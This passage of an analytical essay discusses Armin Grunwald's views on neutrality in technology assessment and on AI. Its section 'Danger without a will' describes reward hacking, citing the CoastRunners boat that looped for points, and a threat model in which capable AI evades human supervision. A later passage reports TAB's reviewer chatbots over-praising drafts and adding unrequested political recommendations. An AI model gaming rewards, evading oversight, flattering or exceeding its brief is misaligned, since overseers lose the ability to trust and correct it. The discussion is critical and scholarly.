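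The two closures show that a neutral office can be shut down, but not that an openly political one would have survived. The Flemish case may even suggest that political ties make an office more vulnerable. Some politicians there saw the institute as belonging to the socialists and Greens who had championed it, and it was closed after those parties had lost influence. TAB has lasted since 1990 on strict balance between the parties. Delvenne and Parotte anticipate such counterexamples, replying that good work or powerful friends might explain an office's survival just as well. That is fair, but the same doubt applies to their own cases.

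In place of neutrality they recommend the ideas of the Belgian philosopher Chantal Mouffe. She thinks that deep political conflict never ends in rational agreement, and that a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to compete. She also thinks that a group learns what it stands for partly by working out whom it opposes. The two want TA institutes to state their values, identify their allies and opponents, and turn down projects that conflict with their beliefs. They also want institutes to examine their own visions of the future, and cite earlier work that Grunwald co-wrote on how visions influence research agendas and funding. This would in effect apply to TA the kind of analysis he applied to nanotechnology.

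### The exchange that began in Vienna

Grunwald and Delvenne had a spontaneous argument in June 2018 at a conference in Vienna on TA and values. It was memorable enough that the editors of a German TA journal brought the two together again for a joint interview, published as *Balancing engagement and neutrality in technology assessment* (Grunwald, Delvenne and colleagues, 2019).

Grunwald's main argument there was that TA is not neutral about the political system but has to be unbiased about particular technologies. Its roots in Dewey and Habermas commit it to democracy, which means including everyone, and that rules out favouring one side's interests at the start. Delvenne did not think TA's stance on technologies could be separated from its stance on the political system. Following the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he held that societies shape their technologies and their political order together,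 so choosing between technologies already involves choosing how to live.

Delvenne and Grunwald also argued about Habermas. Delvenne, like Mouffe, took Habermas to believe that rational discussion can in principle resolve disagreement. Grunwald called this a common misreading. He said that consensus is a guiding ideal and that conflicts are "the motor of democracy". Given this reply, their philosophical positions were closer than the labels suggest.

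Grunwald then blurred his own position by conceding that the honest broker may take a clear public standpoint and even put one technology ahead of the others, for example in the energy transition, provided that a properly inclusive assessment has led to that result. A lobbyist, by contrast, starts with the conclusion. Still, Grunwald's broker can end up narrowing the choice, which Pielke's was supposed to widen. TAB does not allow itself to go this far, and in 2026 Grunwald again praised the office for offering parliament alternatives instead of categorical recommendations.

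In the 2026 interview, Grunwald says TA "has to take a stand" when populist movements try to strip groups such as immigrants or religious minorities of civil rights, or to abolish inclusive democracy. He had said nearly the same in 2019: "TA cannot stay neutral in case democracy comes under pressure". He had even used Pielke's other term and called for TA to be an issue advocate for democracy. In 2026 he mainly adds a more exact description of what would count as a threat.

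His critics have changed their position at least as much as he has. In a 2024 handbook chapter, *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte quote his 2019 sentence with approval. Delvenne had already presented Mouffe in 2019 as an addition to Habermas, not a replacement, and he and Parotte now play down the contrast between the two kinds of theory. They even allow that institutes might resist anti-democratic politics without giving up the "performance of neutrality" that many institutes value, though the word "performance" suggests that they still do not believe in that neutrality.

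Grunwald and Delvenne still disagree about whether anyone can be neutral about a particular technology. Grunwald's position is stronger in ordinary cases, because a researcher can want a fair society and still compare two kinds of battery honestly, and a reader can check the comparison. His two levels are much harder to separate when a technology is itself a means of controlling people, like the surveillance equipment sought by the dictator in his own example. If an elected government wanted the same equipment to watch a minority, Grunwald's principles would oblige TA to object. TA would then be taking sides on a specific technology, as Delvenne says it always does.

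### Whether TAB could take a stand

TAB probably could not do what Grunwald asks of TA in general. Its contract requires ideological neutrality, and the consensus rule covers finished reports as well as the choice of subjects. Grunwald values this arrangement because it prevents both "socialist" and "conservative" reports. It would also prevent a report that named one of the parliamentary groups as a danger to democracy, since that group would have to agree to it. Delvenne and Parotte point out that far-right members already sit on the boards of several European TA offices. So far these members are in the minority and mostly silent about technology. Like every other group, the AfD has a rapporteur for TAB.

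TAB could move partway toward the advocacy that Grunwald described in 2019 without breaking its rules. It could write, for instance, that if parliament wants to protect the constitutional right to equal treatment, it should not let the police use a system that wrongly flags members of one minority far more often than other people. No group could easily object to that condition in public. This would be valuable advice, but it would fall short of what Grunwald described because it addresses the system and not the party that wants to buy it.

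He does not say who should do the rest. ITAS is the more obvious candidate, because it has its own basic funding and needs no party's approval to publish. But Grunwald heads both bodies. A party group that ITAS attacked would have little reason to keep treating TAB as neutral, and the consensus rule would let it delay TAB's next list of projects.

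## Grunwald's views on artificial intelligence and digitalisation

Grunwald speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) in his own name and takes sides more freely than TAB can. In his interview with Frigo, he was asked what it means to be a human thinker in a world "dominated by AI", and he objected to the wording. He replied that an AI system consists of algorithms, software and huge amounts of data, and that its strength is sophisticated statistics. He said it has no will or intentions and "just calculates".

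Grunwald concludes that AI cannot dominate anyone by itself, and he offers two explanations of why people feel that it does. One is that they trust the results of AI systems and give up thinking and deciding for themselves, against Immanuel Kant's advice to have the courage to use one's own understanding. The other is that they really are dominated by the companies that steer the development of AI for their own business purposes. People who fear "the AI" overlook these companies. Grunwald therefore calls technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt, "the ideology of the powerful", because it lets the powerful forget their responsibility.

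Grunwald's two explanations fit together less well than he suggests. In the first, "we humans" are to blame for failing to shape a world with AI in it, while in the second a few Silicon Valley firms are to blame. If a firm designs a product so that people will trust it, the firm seems more to blame than the people who trust it. Grunwald does not say how he would divide the blame.

Grunwald regularly discusses AI in the German media. ITAS lists a January 2024 interview on AI with the broadcaster Domradio, and its July 2026 newsletter lists a 17 July appearance on *Tagesschau*, the main public television news programme, about AI's opportunities and dangers.

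### The inferior human

Grunwald's book *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("The Inferior Human", 2019) is about the future of humanity in the face of algorithms, AI and robots, and how people see themselves beside these machines. He returned to the theme in July 2026 in *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie*, where he argues that a feeling of inferiority has spread along with a technical picture of the human being. In this picture the brain is a computer, memory is data storage, the sense organs are sensors and the nerves are cables.

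Such pictures of human beings tend to follow the leading technology of their time. In 1748, when Newton's mechanics set the standard for science, the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie described man as a mechanical machine. Anyone who accepts the digital version will compare people with computers by performance, which leaves out freedom and responsibility. By that measure, people look moody, selfish and morally unreliable next to algorithms that seem tireless, fair and objective.

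This argument does not depend on AI being weak, so it holds up better today than many sceptical books from 2019. AI now beats people at far more tasks, but Grunwald objects to measuring a person by performance. His evidence that the feeling has spread is weaker, since at that point in the article he cites only his own work from 2019 and no survey.

He also applies the argument to technology assessment itself, calling the human being a blind spot of the field because researchers consider people only in roles such as expert, consumer or stakeholder. He thinks they should also ask how a technology changes people's understanding of themselves. One of his examples is the passenger in a self-driving car, who used to make decisions and is now only subject to them.

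Grunwald sat on the federal transport ministry's ethics commission on automated and connected driving in 2016 and 2017. In Naratek's 2022 interview *Identifying technology risks in time*, he said it was still controversial who is responsible when an automated decision goes wrong. He mentioned the programmer and an ethics panel as candidates, but not the manufacturer, although he ended by calling for early regulation of large corporations' new technologies.

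In the same interview he predicted that the greatest changes would come from digitalisation as a process that runs through the whole of society, not from any single field such as AI. That prediction looked more convincing before ChatGPT appeared later that year. Grunwald may have since shifted his emphasis, as a 2026 book chapter of his is titled *The Social Process of AI-Fueled Digitalization*.

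### The Ethics Council's test

On 20 March 2023 the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and government on ethical questions, published *Humans and Machines*, a 287-page opinion on AI. The Bundestag had prompted the opinion, which took the council more than two years. According to a KIT statement, *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (Landgraf, 2023), Grunwald belonged to the working group that drafted the text and contributed his knowledge of technological change and TA.

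The council's central question about any use of AI is whether it extends or diminishes human agency. It uses the term "authorship" to mean that people act for their own reasons and can answer for what they do. The question arises whenever somebody delegates a task to a machine, especially a decision that used to need a person. Grunwald said that even delegating a decision completely can serve human autonomy, as long as it does not lead to discrimination and experts keep control where people's fates are at stake.

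The council examined four fields: medicine, education, public administration, and public communication and opinion formation. Grunwald saw potential in all of them, for instance where AI evaluates data to prepare a decision. He wanted each application judged separately, because the same software can expand human agency in one setting and reduce it in another. A radiologist, for example, gains agency when she uses a program to catch tumours she might have missed, but loses it if the hospital then cuts her time per scan so far that she can only confirm the program's findings.

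The test is harder to apply when some people gain and others lose. Software that ranks benefit applications might free welfare office staff for more useful work but give applicants scores they cannot challenge. Asking whether the software is "extending or diminishing" agency does not settle whose agency matters more.

Grunwald summarised the opinion by saying that people must "have the last word". His main worry was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result over human considerations, which could gradually cost people their freedom. The same bias weakens the safeguard, because an official who trusts the machine will approve its result. Human sign-off is therefore not enough. Grunwald's demand for *expert* control addresses this problem, though experts are expensive and can have the same bias.

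Grunwald no longer sits on the German Ethics Council, although its undated profile *Armin Grunwald* still lists him as a member. In October 2024 the council named him alongside two colleagues who stayed on, separately from the people the Bundestag's president had just appointed (German Ethics Council, 2024). Its 2025 member list includes those two colleagues but not him, and he is also missing from the 2026 list (German Ethics Council, 2025, 2026). He probably left in 2025, when a four-year term that began in 2021 would have ended.

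### Ten rules for the digital world

Grunwald has since helped to write a much shorter text, *The Power of 10* (Spiekermann-Hoff, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ten rules for the digital world, modelled on the Ten Commandments. He is one of seven authors, so the text is only partly evidence of his own views. A larger group of European academics and professionals had worked out the rules over eight months from autumn 2024. Its members disagreed about religion, and they worded the rules so that nobody needs a faith to accept them.

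The second rule, "Do not wrongfully attribute humanity to machines," is the closest to Grunwald's argument. Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues object to product language in which machines "think" when they process data, or show "emotion" when they match statistical patterns. They advise users not to form personal relationships with chatbots, and designers not to simulate a first-person perspective. The advice to designers would change existing products more than most of the other rules, since chatbots could presumably never say "I".

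Grunwald had given a reason for such a rule in 2022, when Naratek asked him about robots that respond to feelings. A robot in a dementia ward may help the patients and relieve a short-staffed home. But even if the robot does its job well, people with dementia or very lonely people might mistake its programmed feelings for real ones, and he thought that patients have a right to human company.

The tenth rule is to prevent the concentration of power. It matches Grunwald's concern about Silicon Valley, but its advice is modest. Users should pay trustworthy local providers, and professionals should support open-source systems that work with one another. Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues chose to address individuals because earlier efforts had dealt mostly with organisations, engineering and law, and because laws don't apply across borders. That gap is real, but if a handful of companies hold the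 power, as Grunwald says, a rule for private conduct seems a weak way to limit it.

The paper is dismissive of the technology itself. It contrasts "the current sleight-of-hand" of chatbots with talk of machines that have "superhuman abilities", citing the scenario *AI 2027* as an example. The advice about honest product language does not depend on this low opinion, because a machine can be extremely capable without being a person.

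### Danger without a will

Grunwald could be right that AI has no will and still underrate the danger. Technology assessment exists because things without intentions, such as asbestos, do harm that nobody planned. Grunwald would agree with that, but he denies that an AI system could take control from people who have not given it up.

Some of the field's best-known researchers fear this. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that people could lose control of AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 and has since warned that people may not be able to control machines smarter than they are.

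The worry starts with training, where developers reward a model for high scores as a stand-in for what they want, a model that helps people. A model can score well by doing the task or by fooling whoever grades it, and training reinforces whichever works. A much more capable system might then get round human supervision in the same way, if supervision kept it from scoring well. None of this requires a will in Grunwald's sense, only calculation.

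There is good evidence for the early part of the chain. The standard example is from 2016, when the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI rewarded the program for points, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. It scored more points than human players did on average but never finished the course.

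The program had no will, and nobody had trusted its results too much, yet it did something its developers did not want. This partly undercuts Grunwald's claim that the dominance of AI "happens on the side of humans", but only partly, because the developers had chosen a poor reward. His comparison of robots with wheelchairs and washing machines also fits badly, because a washing machine does not work out its own way to reach a goal.

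The example of the boat going round in circles makes the mechanism behind Christiano's warning more credible, but it does not show that a more capable system would escape control. The program did not evade human supervision, and its developers could switch it off.

Grunwald's point about responsibility still holds. OpenAI's developers chose the reward, and only they could answer for that choice. Christiano's warning does not divert attention from the companies, because it concerns how they train their models. It is not deterministic either, since people who warn of a risk usually hope that others will act on it. Grunwald is right to criticise loose talk of "the AI" taking over, but wrong to treat the fear of losing control as a distraction from the firms.

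The main gap in his argument is that being responsible for a technology does not mean being able to control it. A company can be fully responsible for a system that it can no longer stop. Rejecting technological determinism establishes that people make technology and could have made it differently, but not that they can still change course later. Grunwald concedes that innovation may become too fast for anyone to steer.

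### Whether AI can assess technology

Frigo also asked whether AI could do Grunwald's job. Grunwald answered that ChatGPT's reply to a question about the consequences of gene editing would probably be better than nonsense. But he called such a reply a simulation of technology assessment, and measured it against his three elements of anticipation, inclusion and complexity management, as well as the demand for transparency.

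Grunwald's objection about anticipation is that AI can only extend patterns in old data, while people can think about the future without such data or even against it. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, somewhat weakens this objection because it learned from shapes that researchers had already measured and can predict ones that nobody has measured. In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

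AlphaFold fits Grunwald's description of AI, since it does extend patterns in old data. But its results suggest that extending them can achieve more than he implies, and can produce knowledge nobody had before.

AI may also be good at judging technologies that do not exist yet, but AlphaFold does not show this, because a laboratory can check its predictions of protein shapes. Skill at short-range forecasts or mathematical proofs would not settle the matter either, since both have an agreed way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers who assess a new material or a care robot may have to wait decades to learn whether they were right, as people did with asbestos. Much of their work is also finding out which questions matter, and the outcome depends on what parliaments and companies do after reading the report.

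Grunwald also contrasts AI with human researchers too sharply. He says elsewhere in the interview that nobody has data from the future, and that researchers use scientific models and theories instead, which an AI system can also do. For the earliest stage of a technology, his own hermeneutic TA studies the visions that people have already put into words, and there is plenty of data on those.

Grunwald's next objection, about complexity management, is that AI's main criterion of relevance is statistical frequency, whereas researchers who scan the horizon look for weak signals that are still rare. This is too simple as a general description, because a user can also tell a chatbot to look for what is rare or unusual in a text. But TAB's own experience gives it some support as a warning about searching large collections of text. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues,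 2026) describes two pilot projects in which TAB's staff used generative AI. In one, they looked for trends in infrastructure by using topic modelling to sort more than 1.2 million social media posts and newspaper items into themes, which generative AI then summarised.

An unbalanced collection of texts distorted the results, and some results were false, so the staff spent a lot of time checking them. But the method also helped them confirm what they had found by hand and discover gaps in it. A tool that ranked everything by frequency could still be useful as a second search alongside a human one.

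Grunwald is more convincing about inclusion. The people whom a technology will affect may never have heard of it, so their views cannot be in the data. AI can simulate a discussion among them, but he insists that this does not replace real participation. TAB tried something close to such a simulation in its other pilot, in which staff set up three chatbots to review drafts as a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a "societal sounding board" meant to represent a varied public. In October 2025, they tested the chatbots in Bern with colleagues from other European parliamentary TA offices, using one of the network's reports.

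The chatbots were good at spotting repetition and statements based more on hype than on events. They also gave useful hints on wording and possible bias. However, their feedback was incomplete, and they praised the successful parts too much. They sometimes added unrequested political recommendations, which is a serious fault because TAB is supposed to offer options, although its human authors have slipped into recommendations too.

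A chatbot of this kind can help a researcher find passages that are hard to follow, but it cannot represent a nursing-home resident who has never encountered a care robot. Even if it predicted her opinion correctly, she would have a democratic claim to give it herself. But this objection applies to every study that researchers write without consulting citizens. TAB based its deepfakes report mainly on research literature and legal advice. If that report counts as TA, the absence of citizens cannot by itself disqualify a report written by AI.

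The objection about transparency is that AI systems are black boxes, so nobody can scrutinise their results or trace them back to the data. Scrutinising a result is a separate problem from tracing its origin. If a chatbot wrote out a mathematical proof, a reader could check every step without knowing how the chatbot had arrived at it.

Nobody can check a TA report as completely as that. But if one of Grunwald's if/then chains includes every premise, a reader can test it regardless of who wrote it. It is much harder to see what the writer left out and why. Readers can ask a human team about omissions and hold somebody to the answer. A chatbot would answer too, but its explanation might have little to do with how it produced the text. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of an assessment, but a weaker reason to say that AI cannot contribute to its substance.

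Grunwald wants AI in the "toolbox" of TA, to analyse data and simulate possible futures, and his view matches TAB's practice. Mehler and colleagues report that AI clearly saves time on small, repetitive tasks such as translating text and describing images. They found no significant overall saving on more complex tasks, because someone with technical knowledge always has to check the results, which takes a long time. The practitioners in Bern were divided, and some thought the chatbots slowed them down.

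ITAS researchers have also begun to interview TAB's staff about how the tools are changing their work. In the first four interviews, staff said that research had become somewhat faster, but that generative AI leads people to produce more text, which others then need AI to process. Four interviews are very little evidence, but if the pattern holds, TAB could come to depend on these tools without anyone deciding that it should.
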